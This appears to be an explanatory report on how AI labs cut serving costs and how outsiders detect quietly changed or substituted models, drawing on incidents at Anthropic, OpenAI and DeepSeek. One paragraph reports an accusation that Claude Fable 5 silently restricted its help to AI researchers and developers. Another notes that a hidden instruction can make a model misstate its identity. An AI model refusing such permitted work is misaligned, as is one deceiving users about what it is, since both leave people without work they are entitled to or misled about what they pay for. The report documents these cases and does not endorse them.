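Shorter answers save tokens too. A lab can set a hard limit, at which the server stops writing, or tell the model to be brief. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, shows that accuracy can drop abruptly as a hard limit is tightened. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 93% with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 92% with 512, but only 52% with 256, because the server cut off 59% of the answers. A generous limit saves little, since most answers would have fitted anyway, and a tight one visibly ruins answers. An instruction to be brief, like the one Anthropic added to Claude Code, is harder to notice because the answer still looks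 complete.

Long conversations are expensive because their key-value caches take up a lot of memory. At its maximum conversation length, the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model needs over four times as much memory for the cache as for its weights. To shrink the cache, a lab can drop the oldest messages, limit how much text enters the conversation, or replace old material with a summary, which engineers call compaction. OpenAI's agent software limits the output of each tool to 10,000 tokens by default, though the model can request a different limit. OpenAI's developer guide recommends compaction and keeping the model's reasoning from one turn to the next to make agents more efficient.

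The summary may leave out something that matters later, and dropping context altogether is riskier. 程's *OpenAI公布GPT-5.6自进化秘籍！翁荔被曝回归* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes GPT-5.6 Sol's attempt at ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles whose rules the model has to work out by trial and error. The standard test software discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped older history, and the model scored 13.3% on the public puzzles. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the history, the model scored 38.3% and used a sixth as many output tokens. The test's makers wanted simple software and weren't trying to save money, but a lab that discards context to save money risks the same problem. The model has to redo the reasoning it lost, and the lab pays for the extra tokens. Users might also see the model repeat itself or ignore earlier instructions.

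### Sending the request to a cheaper model

Engineers use "routing" for two things. OpenAI routes requests between data centres and types of chip according to location and spare capacity, which is an exact saving as long as the same model answers. Routing between models, where a program sends requests it classifies as easy to a smaller model, is a lossy saving.

OpenAI charges 80% less for GPT-5.6 Luna than for GPT-5.6 Sol. If its costs differ by the same proportion and both models write the same number of tokens, sending 60% of requests to Luna instead of Sol would cut the total cost by 48%. A good router could achieve most of this saving with little harm, because many requests do not need the larger model.

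A smaller model is not always worse. Luna scored 80.9 on Terminal-Bench at max effort, while the more expensive GPT-5.6 Terra scored 75.7 at high effort. The risk is in questions that look easy but are not. Users would notice if one answer was good and the next was careless.

A provider can tell users that it chooses a model for them, but in model substitution, the customer asks and pays for one model and receives another. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe two motives. A provider could replace a large model such as Llama 3.1 405B with the 70B version, which has about a sixth as many weights, and keep the savings, or it could send requests to a less busy model when the requested one is overloaded. They also count an undisclosed quantized version as a substitute and warn that such changes might affect a model's safety. The substitute would probably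 reply faster, but apart from that, customers would have to infer the switch from the answers, which is harder if the provider substitutes the cheaper model only some of the time.

### Serving fewer requests

Rationing makes a shortage visible. A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens a customer can use per minute, and a subscriber's usage limit does much the same over hours or days. Labs can also put customers in a queue or tighten limits when demand is highest. Higher prices lead some customers to buy less, and discounts at quiet times, like those DeepSeek gave at night, lead some to wait. A lab can also reserve an expensive service for a few customers. OpenAI has tested Ultrafast mode, which runs GPT-5.6 Sol much faster, with an initial group of companies. It plans to use what it learns to guide wider deployment as capacity grows.

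Refusing a modest share of requests can greatly shorten the wait for the rest. In the queueing model from Microsoft's GAUSS report, a lab running at 95% of capacity drops to 80% if it turns away 16% of its requests, and the average wait falls by almost four fifths. The lab could shorten the wait about as much by using 16% less computing for each request, for example by shortening the reasoning, and users would not see an error message.

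Users would notice random refusals much more easily than shortened reasoning. If the lab refuses 16% of requests at random, a person who sends ten has an 83% chance of meeting at least one refusal, and knows at once what has happened. Suppose the lab instead shortens the reasoning, and the model's success rate falls from 80% to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, a customer would need to grade about 2,900 tasks from before the change and as many from after it. Most people would see only an occasional failure, which they might blame on bad luck or on their own prompt.

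Customers whose requests are refused also learn that the lab is short of capacity, and they have an immediate reason to try a competitor. The lab loses the payment for each request it turns away, but it can charge full price for an answer from a substituted or quantized model. A lab that cares mainly about the next few months may therefore prefer to lower quality slightly without telling customers rather than limit requests openly.

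When customers pay by the token, higher prices make a lab less tempted to quietly cut the model's effort, because they lower demand and bring in more money per token. For subscriptions, the lab can openly raise the fee or tighten usage limits, but subscribers notice both, so a quiet cut is more tempting.

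## What have labs changed after release, and what did they say about it?

Most of what outsiders know about changes to models after release began with complaints. Users notice that a model has got worse, the lab looks into it, and days or weeks later it may publish an explanation that outsiders can only partly check. Anthropic has published two unusually detailed explanations, so its failures take up more of the record than its competitors' do, but that doesn't show it has had more failures.

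### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

In August 2025 three faults in Anthropic's serving software overlapped, according to the company's technical account as summarized by InfoQ (2025), a news site for software developers. A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August. A wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, corrupted some output from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, which explains the 56.5-hour decline that Willison recorded. The same setting also affected Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. It disrupted the step that shortlists the most likely next tokens and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

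Users saw odd characters, broken code or weaker answers. In The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admits that the problems went unnoticed internally for too long. The routing error began on 5 August and affected few requests at first. Anthropic described it publicly five weeks later, on 9 September, and thanked users whose detailed reports had helped to isolate the bugs. It added an older model, Opus 3, to the list of affected models on 12 September and published the full account on 17 September. Anthropic's remedy was to repair the software, and its status-page notices, *Model output quality* (2025), mention no refunds or credits.

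In its notice of 9 September, Anthropic also pledged that it would "never intentionally degrade model quality as a result of demand or other factors", and it has repeated that pledge ever since. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, reads this as a direct reply to users who thought Anthropic was trying to save money on running its models. Anthropic was more specific in its technical account, which Willison quotes, saying that it never lowers quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load".

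The faults support Anthropic's account. A corrupted answer takes about as much computing as a correct one, and a customer who has to ask again costs more. The compiler fault is a partial exception, since it affected an approximate method of shortlisting tokens, and programmers use such methods to save time. But the harm came from an error in how the compiler translated the code, which Anthropic had no reason to want.

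### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The decline of Claude Code is harder to judge because Anthropic made all three changes behind it deliberately. It lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March and restored it on 7 April. On 26 March it began discarding old reasoning from idle sessions, but a bug caused the discarding to continue until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. From 16 to 20 April, it also instructed the model to write shorter answers, capping the length of final answers and limiting the text between the model's actions to 25 words.

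The first two changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the third also affected the new Opus 4.7. Anthropic says developers using its API were unaffected. Because each change reached different users at different times, together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments hid the memory bug from Anthropic's staff, who needed more than a week to find its cause.

Users began complaining about Claude in early March. The best-known complaint was an analysis on the programming site GitHub, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD (summarized in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, Nolan, 2026). According to the analysis, Claude used to read several files before changing any code, but now it tended to start editing at once, made more mistakes and needed more correction. Laurenzo linked this to shallower reasoning. Boris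 Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the model was reasoning as much as before and that Anthropic had only stopped showing users the full text of the reasoning.

Laurenzo's analysis puts the shift between late February and early March, so part of it came before the first of the three changes that Anthropic later gave as causes. Cherny mentioned another possible cause, the "adaptive thinking" that Anthropic introduced in early February, which lets Opus 4.6 decide how much to reason about each task. This too can save tokens, but Anthropic does not list it among the causes of the decline. Some of the complaints may therefore have come from a change that Anthropic has not acknowledged, or from no change at all. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* suggests that people may simply have grown used to a model that had once amazed them.

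Anthropic's explanation changed over those weeks. It had announced the lower effort setting in a message inside the product, and on 6 March Cherny told users how to change it. When complaints grew, executives said that the company had made its changes to reduce delays and respond to feedback about tokens, and that it had listed them in its public changelog. Anthropic published its full postmortem (an account of what went wrong) on 23 April, 50 days after the first change and four weeks after the memory bug appeared. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many users felt the company had spent that time blaming them.

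Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers on the day of the postmortem. The reset gave some usage back to people whose allowance the memory bug had used up, but it did little for those who had spent weeks correcting bad code. Anthropic also set the default effort to high for most models and even higher for Opus 4.7. It promised to test every system prompt change more widely and to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less intelligent.

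### Was Anthropic short of computing?

Many users suspected that Anthropic had weakened Claude because it was short of chips, or because it wanted them for Mythos, a larger model announced in April. Anthropic told Axios that the lower effort had nothing to do with computing limits or Mythos.

Anthropic was almost certainly short of computing power. It told Nolan that its infrastructure had been "stretched to meet" demand for Claude, "particularly at peak hours". It had suffered outages and tightened usage limits at busy times. In an internal memo, OpenAI's revenue chief called Anthropic's failure to secure enough computing power a "strategic misstep", though a competitor's opinion is weak evidence.

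A shortage gives Anthropic a motive but doesn't show that it acted on it. The question is hard because the reason Anthropic gave overlaps with the one its critics suspect. Cherny said users had complained that Claude used too many tokens. Subscribers care about tokens mainly because they count toward usage limits, and labs set those limits because tokens take computing to produce. Anthropic lists making users' limits last longer as one advantage of medium effort, and the same reduction in tokens also saves Anthropic computing.

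The cut also reached many flat-fee subscribers, from whom a lab gains most by using less computing. Nolan reports that people on the Pro plan could not change the lower setting in Claude's desktop app or in Cowork, a related product for office work. When Anthropic first considered raising the default again, Cherny proposed starting with the Teams and Enterprise plans.

On the other side, Anthropic told users about the change and gave many of them a way to undo it, which makes a secret cut less likely. It then went back to spending more computing on each answer while it was still short of chips. In late April, after the reversal, it was still waiting for major new capacity from Amazon and Google, which it expected "in the coming months". Either the shortage had not driven the original decision, or customers' anger had turned out to hurt the company more than the saved computing helped it.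 The available evidence doesn't settle which.

Anthropic repeated its pledge in the postmortem: "We never intentionally degrade our models." Taken literally, the pledge is compatible with what happened, because the weights and the inference software stayed the same. But Anthropic made medium effort the default even though its own tests had shown that the model was slightly less intelligent at that setting. The pledge therefore does not seem to cover default settings, at least when the company believes that users will get something in return, so it is not a promise that the product will not get worse.

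Outside measurements provide limited evidence. Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but this large figure comes from a single team's own work. Nolan also cites tests in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security weakness in 52% of programming tasks, against 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These scores are nearly equal and come from different models, so they cannot show that any one model declined.

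### OpenAI's routers, bugs and shortages

OpenAI's first large dispute of this kind came with the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. ChatGPT began using a router to choose among several GPT-5 variants for each request, and users lost access to older models they liked. Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of a drop in performance and that many blamed the router. OpenAI had, however, introduced the router openly.

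OpenAI also found that a fault in the router had sent some questions to weaker models than it should have, according to *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5 Faults and Restores GPT-4 Access as Enterprise Demand Soars*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. This is one of the few faults on record that would have lowered the lab's costs while it lasted. OpenAI apologized, worked on a repair and gave paying customers access to the older GPT-4o again. The fault seems unlikely to have been a deliberate saving, because the launch of OpenAI's most closely watched product would have been a poor time to cut costs quietly.

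A month later, users began to report that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, was getting worse. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) says that neither the Codex team's own use of the product nor its main statistics showed any immediate sign of a problem. The team still assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full-time, and made it easier for users to attach a report to a particular session. Anthropic's internal tests had twice missed real faults, which suggests that these steps were sensible.

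*GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, reports that in May 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, acknowledged that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 worse there over the previous 48 hours. It says he announced a complete fix the next day. The same site's *ChatGPT Pro Quietly Drops 'Heavy' Thinking as r/codex Erupts With Nerf Complaints* reports that OpenAI removed the "Heavy" reasoning option from ChatGPT's Pro plan that month. If so, this was a deliberate change with an obvious saving, since the name suggests the most expensive kind of answer. But users could see that the option was gone. The article also describes a theory that OpenAI was secretly routing Codex users to other models, but the users' only evidence was their own impressions.

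The shortage was more visible in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol reached paying users on 9 July, and some developers used up a five-hour allowance in two minutes because the model can run several agents at once. *OpenAI 一夜重置全员额度，800 万开发者集体「续命」*, from the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, reports that Sottiaux's team rushed out an optimization on 14 July to make Sol use fewer tokens. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the "heroic" efforts of the inference staff and warned that service might fluctuate in the short term.

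雷峰网 presents the optimization as a benefit to users, because it made their allowances last longer. It does not explain how the optimization worked, so OpenAI may have lowered Sol's reasoning effort or merely removed unnecessary steps. As with Claude Code, both users and the lab had reason to want fewer tokens, so the saving alone does not show whether OpenAI made the change for users or for itself.

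That September, within days of GPT-6 Astra's launch, users said that the model had become much less capable. Some in China made a more serious accusation, that OpenAI was sending their requests to a cheaper model, according to *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026) from 快科技, another Chinese technology site. That would be model substitution, because they were paying for Astra. Users elsewhere mostly complained that they could not connect. 快科技 blames a shortage of computing power but offers no direct evidence, and it quotes no explanation from OpenAI.

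On 15 September OpenAI released a new version of its app, and some users said it solved part of the problem. If they were right, part of the cause was probably in the app, perhaps in the settings it sent with each request. OpenAI would not have needed to update the app to stop a secret substitution on its own servers. But users' impressions after an update are no more reliable than their impressions before it, so the accusation remains unproven.

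OpenAI was certainly short of capacity, and it dealt with this openly in other ways. It first offered Astra only to business customers of its cybersecurity platform, which left many subscribers waiting. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that Altman apologized and offered them usage resets. OpenAI also stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200 plan to relieve pressure on its systems, according to a news item listed in DoNews' *DeepSeek推迟V4 Pro下线至9月14日并延续API服务* (2026).

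### DeepSeek's plan to redirect V4 Pro

DeepSeek announced a change that would look like fraud if a lab made it in secret. On 9 September 2026, it told customers that requests for its flagship, V4 Pro, would go to a smaller new model, V4.1 Flash. The next day, it released Flash and postponed the switch until noon on 14 September, Beijing time. Programs that requested "deepseek-v4-pro" would have kept working, but Flash would have answered until DeepSeek released a V4.1 Pro, for which it gave no date.

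DeepSeek (2026) said that Flash would let it serve more users at a lower cost. Flash uses 16 billion parameters per output token, compared with 49 billion for V4 Pro, which reduces the computation per token by about two thirds. DeepSeek promised to bill redirected requests at Flash's prices. This would have cut the peak price of a million output tokens by 70%, from $3.96 to $1.20, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), a guide by Yotta Labs, which sells access to AI models. DeepSeek would have passed on roughly the whole saving per token and gained from having more capacity to sell.

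The email to customers said Flash had surpassed V4 Pro "across all key metrics", according to a copy a user posted on the forum Hacker News under the title *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*. DeepSeek's own test results, which Yotta Labs reproduces, are more mixed.

| Test | V4.1 Flash | V4 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long programming tasks) | 74.2 | 62.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 90.6 | 87.9 |
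| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 36.8 | 42.7 |

Customers who use the model to write software would probably have got better results from the switch, at less than a third of the price. Those who ask it difficult factual questions would have received cheaper but worse answers. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) collects the objections of developers who had tested their products on V4 Pro. One developer, who makes educational software, has to review its safety again whenever the underlying model changes, because each model follows safety instructions a little differently. Four days is little time for such a review, and OpenAI gave developers six months before withdrawing its image models.

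DeepSeek cancelled the switch on 11 September, before it took effect. IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026) reports that the company would keep offering V4 Pro at the same prices in response to users' needs. No V4 Pro customer was redirected under the plan, although some accounts from the day the switch was announced treat it as certain.

On 10 September, DeepSeek did begin redirecting requests for the older and cheaper V4 Flash to V4.1 Flash, at lower prices. On 17 October, it replaced the weights behind the name "deepseek-flash" with a version that scored higher on DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek announced both changes, and they probably helped most customers. But they show that a model name in a DeepSeek customer's code does not guarantee a fixed set of weights, whereas Anthropic's identifiers are supposed to.

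### Limits that everyone could see

Labs also responded to shortages by openly rationing use. A typical subscription has one allowance for each five-hour period and another for each week. These limits stop a few heavy users from taking all the capacity in one afternoon, and they cap how much any one user can cost the lab. The labs changed the limits often during 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Lab | Change |
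|---|---|---|
| By mid-April | Anthropic | Tightens limits at peak hours |
| April | Anthropic | Tests a $20 plan without Claude Code on about 2% of new subscribers |
| 6 May | Anthropic | Doubles five-hour limits and ends the peak-hour restriction |
| 13 May | Anthropic | Raises Claude Code's weekly limits by half, at first until 13 July |
| 13 July | OpenAI | Suspends the five-hour limit but keeps the weekly one |
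| 16 August | DeepSeek | Introduces peak prices, twice as high as those at other times |
| September | OpenAI | Stops selling new $200 subscriptions |

Most of the changes between May and July favoured users. On the morning of 13 July, Anthropic extended its higher weekly limits, and less than an hour later OpenAI suspended its five-hour limit and reset everyone's usage. 雷峰网 says both companies were spending money to compete for developers. OpenAI was struggling to keep up with demand for Sol at the time, which suggests that a lab short of chips won't always deliver less.

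DeepSeek raised its prices instead. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) reports increases of up to 1,100% for V4 Pro. The largest was for input already cached on DeepSeek's servers, which rose from 0.025 yuan per million tokens to 0.3 yuan at busy times. DeepSeek (2026) says the lower price at other times makes it easier for customers to schedule flexible work. The increase hurt some customers, but they could see it on the price list before they sent a request.

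### Has any lab secretly lowered quality to save money?

The table sorts the main cases by what the lab did and whether it told users beforehand. "Not reported" means the published accounts mention no advance notice.

| Kind | Case | When | Told beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | GPT-5 router | From August 2025 | Yes |
| Deliberate | Lower default effort in Claude Code | 4 March–7 April 2026 | Yes, in the product |
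| Deliberate | Word limits in Claude Code | 16–20 April 2026 | Not reported |
| Deliberate | "Heavy" option removed from ChatGPT Pro | May 2026 | Reportedly not |
| Deliberate, effect on quality unknown | Token-saving optimization of GPT-5.6 Sol | From 14 July 2026 | Not reported |
| Deliberate | V4 Flash requests sent to V4.1 Flash | From 10 September 2026 | Announced at launch |
| Deliberate, cancelled | V4 Pro requests sent to V4.1 Flash | Planned for 14 September 2026 | Yes |
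| Deliberate saving with a fault | Old reasoning discarded in Claude Code | 26 March–10 April 2026 | Unclear |
| Fault | Anthropic's three serving faults | August–September 2025 | No |
| Fault | GPT-5 questions sent to weaker models | August 2025 | No |
| Fault | Two bugs affecting GPT-5.5 in Codex | May 2026 | No |
| Unproven | GPT-6 Astra requests sent to a cheaper model | September 2026 | OpenAI has not confirmed it |

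None of these cases shows a lab secretly making its answers worse to save money. The closest is probably the discarded reasoning in Claude Code. Even without the bug, Anthropic meant to remove some of the model's earlier reasoning from a resumed session so that its servers would have less text to process, and it is unclear whether users were told in advance. But Anthropic meant to do this only once per idle period, when resuming would otherwise have been slow and expensive for the user, and nothing suggests that it expected the answers to get noticeably worse.

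Labs sometimes limit a model without telling the people affected. In June 2026, Fortune reported an accusation of "secret sabotage" against Anthropic because Claude Fable 5 silently limited what it would do for AI researchers and developers. The limit applied to particular kinds of user, so it was probably not meant to save computing. Still, a lab that is generally open about faults may not disclose every restriction.

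The lack of a proven case is also weaker evidence than it looks. The recorded changes were large enough for users to notice, and most of the explanations come from the companies under suspicion. A lab that competently lowered quality by two or three percent would probably not appear in the table. Proving such a case would require internal messages, records of the lab's settings, or measurements good enough to rule out bugs and chance.

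## Can outsiders detect a change in a served model?

Outsiders can often tell that a served model has changed, but showing that it has got worse is much harder, and showing why is harder still. Most public accusations rest on impressions or small tests, which mislead easily because a model's answers vary at random and people bring it different tasks from week to week. People's expectations also rise, since someone who has had success with easy tasks will usually try harder ones and may blame the model when it fails.

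### How many tasks does a fair test need?

The earlier figure of about 2,900 tasks for detecting a fall in a model's success rate from 80% to 77% comes from a standard formula. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, each run needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent tasks, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. The square bracket is 0.337 and the squared difference is 0.0009, so n is about 2,940. (A common shortcut, which uses the 80% rate for both terms in the bracket, gives about 2,800.) Because the formula squares the difference, small drops need enormous tests.

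| Success rate falls from 80% to | Tasks needed in each run |
|---:|---:|
| 70% | 290 |
| 75% | 1,090 |
| 77% | 2,940 |
| 79% | 25,600 |

Using the same tasks in both runs makes a drop easier to detect, because differences in difficulty cancel out. If the model always solves 60% of the tasks and solves each of the others half the time, about 1,700 attempts per run are enough to detect the same three-point drop. But the result applies only to those tasks.

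Scores can also vary a lot when the model has not changed. Cai and colleagues ran a school mathematics test four times on a small model, Mistral 7B, and found a standard deviation of 6.4 points. With that much variation, a person who ran the test once in March and once in April would see a fall of ten points or more about one time in seven. Scores for most of the other models they tested varied less.

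### The BridgeBench claim

On 12 April 2026, while users were complaining about Claude Code, a company called BridgeMind announced that Claude Opus 4.6 was "nerfed". BridgeMind runs BridgeBench, which includes a test of how often models make things up. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 fell from 83.3% and second place in an earlier run of that test to 68.3% and tenth place in the new one.

BeInCrypto reports that Paul Calcraft, an outside software and AI researcher, called this "incredibly bad science". The first run used six tasks and the second used 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, and Calcraft said this change came mostly from a single result that BridgeMind had not repeated. A community note on the post made a similar objection.

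Calcraft's 87.6% and BridgeMind's 83.3% should describe the same six tasks, so the two figures probably use different measures. If the measures are close, the 24 new tasks averaged about 64%, and their greater difficulty explains nearly all of the fall in the overall score. Six tasks are also far too few for a reliable comparison. If each is scored as a pass or a fail, the margin of error is roughly 30 points either way.

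Willison (2026) notes that the complaints about Claude Code had real causes in the software around the model. But BridgeMind's test probably didn't detect them, because the test came after Anthropic had reversed the first two changes and before it made the third.

A bigger sample does not help if the measurement has changed. Stella Laurenzo's analysis of Claude Code covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening a file), so chance was not its main weakness. But its estimates of reasoning depth covered the period when Anthropic stopped showing the full reasoning, and Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said this had affected some users' measurements. The shift toward editing code sooner is harder to explain by the change in what Anthropic showed, though a change in the work people gave Claude could have contributed.

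### Changed behaviour or lost ability?

In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou of Stanford and Berkeley compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. The result that drew the most attention was a fall in GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers, from 97.6% to 2.4%. Chance could not explain that drop. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the study also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, and found rates of only 2.8% and 7.0%.

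Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, replied that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. Every number in the original test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version that it wasn't, so neither seems to have been working out the answer. The June version also put formatting marks around its code, and the study counted that code as failing to run.

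The criticism is convincing about the model's ability, but the change would still have broken a developer's product if it ran the model's code automatically. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) add in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the two versions were openly different. The criticised study therefore shows how much an update can change a model's behaviour, but it did not detect a secret change by a lab.

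### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

A tester can check whether two services give the same answers at the same rates, without judging the quality of those answers. This works best with open-weight models, because the tester can run a trusted copy and compare it with the suspect service.

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed one such method, model equality testing, which Cai and colleagues then tried against dishonest providers. The tester sends the same prompts to both services, collects several answers from each, and counts how many positions in each pair of answers hold the same token. The distance between the services is

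D = average match within the endpoint's answers + average match within the copy's answers − 2 × average match between the two

If the two services behave identically, D differs from zero only by chance. To allow for chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates D after each shuffle. If the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester flags the endpoint.

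Suppose the trusted copy answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and a cheaper substitute does so 80% of the time. If the provider always uses the substitute, D is 0.08. If it uses the substitute for only a fifth of requests, the endpoint answers "yes" 64% of the time and D falls by a factor of 25, to 0.0032, which makes occasional substitution much harder to detect.

Cai and colleagues consider four ways a provider could cheat: serving a quantized model, sending a random share of requests to a substitute, recognizing test prompts and answering only those honestly, or withholding the information that testers need. In their experiment with 70-billion-parameter Llama models, when 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version, the test flagged the endpoint about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. With smaller models, it caught fewer than 20% of cases even when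 every answer came from the 8-bit version.

Simpler checks did no better. Programs trained to distinguish the quantized models' text from the originals' were right about half the time, no better than guessing, although similar programs can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. Asking a model what it is doesn't work either, because it usually can't report its own size or precision, and a hidden instruction can make it give another model's name.

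### IRIS and API-TAIL

Two newer tests do better when a provider substitutes another model on only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, which prompts the endpoint for random digits or coin flips. Models are bad at producing random numbers, and each is biased in its own way. IRIS first learns the biases of the claimed model from a trusted endpoint, along with those of likely substitutes. It then counts how many of the suspect endpoint's answers look untypical of the claimed model.

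The same count gives an estimate of how many requests the provider substituted:

share substituted = (f − a)/(q − a)

where f is the share of untypical answers from the suspect endpoint, a is the share from the real model and q is the share from the substitute. If these are 23%, 5% and 65%, the provider is substituting about 30% of requests. A trial run beforehand estimates how many requests the test will need.

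Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on 17 models, mixing real answers from two models to imitate a provider that secretly substitutes one for the other in some requests. With 80 requests, IRIS detected the substitution in 85% of cases on average when the substitute wrote 30% of the answers. The rate fell to 67% when it wrote 20%, to 30% when it wrote 10% and to 11% when it wrote 5%. These averages leave out 54 of the 272 pairings because the models were too hard to tell apart. Some of those pairings were of close relatives, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini, and a lab substituting a cheaper model would probably choose a close relative.

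The false-alarm rate was 1.7% on average, but it reached 56% for one pairing. A stricter version of the test lowered the highest rate to 39%, but it caught 78% of cases instead of 85%.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with a different problem, which is that honest hosts also differ from one another. Hosts choose their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens, and some add system prompts or discourage repetition. These choices tend to shift all of a host's answers together, whereas a substitute adds a few answers that look very odd. The tester runs the claimed model's weights over each answer and computes

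z = Σ(s − H)/√(Σσ²)

Here s measures how unlikely each token is under the claimed model, and H and σ² are the mean and variance of s expected when that model generates the token. The tester adjusts the assumed temperature until the batch's scores centre on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the count is higher than legitimate settings normally produce, the tester flags the endpoint. In one set-up, the limit was five answers out of 200.

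API-TAIL wrongly flagged each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. The table shows how often, with 200 requests and answers of up to 400 tokens, it caught a provider that advertised Qwen3.8-27B but served another model.

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
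| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show nominally the same model, so the gap between them probably comes from how the two hosts serve it. Doubling the number of requests did not help with the version from the developer's platform. API-TAIL is still a considerable advance over model equality testing, which in similar tests with short answers detected none of the providers that substituted 10% of requests. An API-TAIL audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes a few minutes on the tester's own chip.

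Resellers have given outsiders good reason to use such tests. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of unofficial API resellers in which about 46% of endpoints failed an identity check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Because the study covered only resellers, it is not evidence that the labs themselves substitute models.

### What these tests miss

The tests detect a different model more reliably than a changed setting. When Zhang and colleagues applied each change to every request, IRIS flagged a different base model 78% of the time, a switch between minimal and high reasoning effort 61% of the time, and a small change in temperature 8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues do not try to catch changes in effort, because under per-token billing a cut shows up in the token count and earns the seller nothing extra. That reasoning does not hold for subscribers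 who pay a lab a flat fee.

API-TAIL deliberately treats some quantized versions of a model as honest. Endpoints with 4-bit weights nearly always passed audits that used short answers. One host openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with longer ones. An endpoint can therefore pass while running at lower precision than the buyer expected, or fail while running the right model.

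A more basic problem is that Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of their leading models. IRIS does not need the weights if it has a trusted endpoint, so a customer could use it to compare a reseller with Anthropic's own API. If the customer suspects Anthropic itself, the only trustworthy comparison is with Anthropic's own past answers.

### Comparing a model with its own past

Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025 and recorded the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply. They compared the averages over successive 24-hour periods and flagged large jumps. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a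 year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices.

The method found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. None of the suspected changes were in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is modest evidence that OpenAI keeps its API models fixed. The method detected a change in GPT-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure, but it cannot distinguish new weights from new software. It could also miss a change that only makes answers shorter, because it checks only one token.

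Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through the marketplace OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. Anthropic's API did not provide them as of March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the text. They look for prompts on which the model is almost undecided between two first tokens, then set the temperature as low as possible. If a small change to the model gives one token a lead of d in its raw score, the model picks that token with probability

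1/(1 + e^(−d/T))

where T is the temperature. With a lead of 0.01, the probability is 50.2% at a temperature of 1 and 73% at a temperature of 0.01, so repeated requests reveal the change much sooner at the low temperature. Finding suitable prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the APIs they tested. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests, which makes continuous tracking of closed models affordable.

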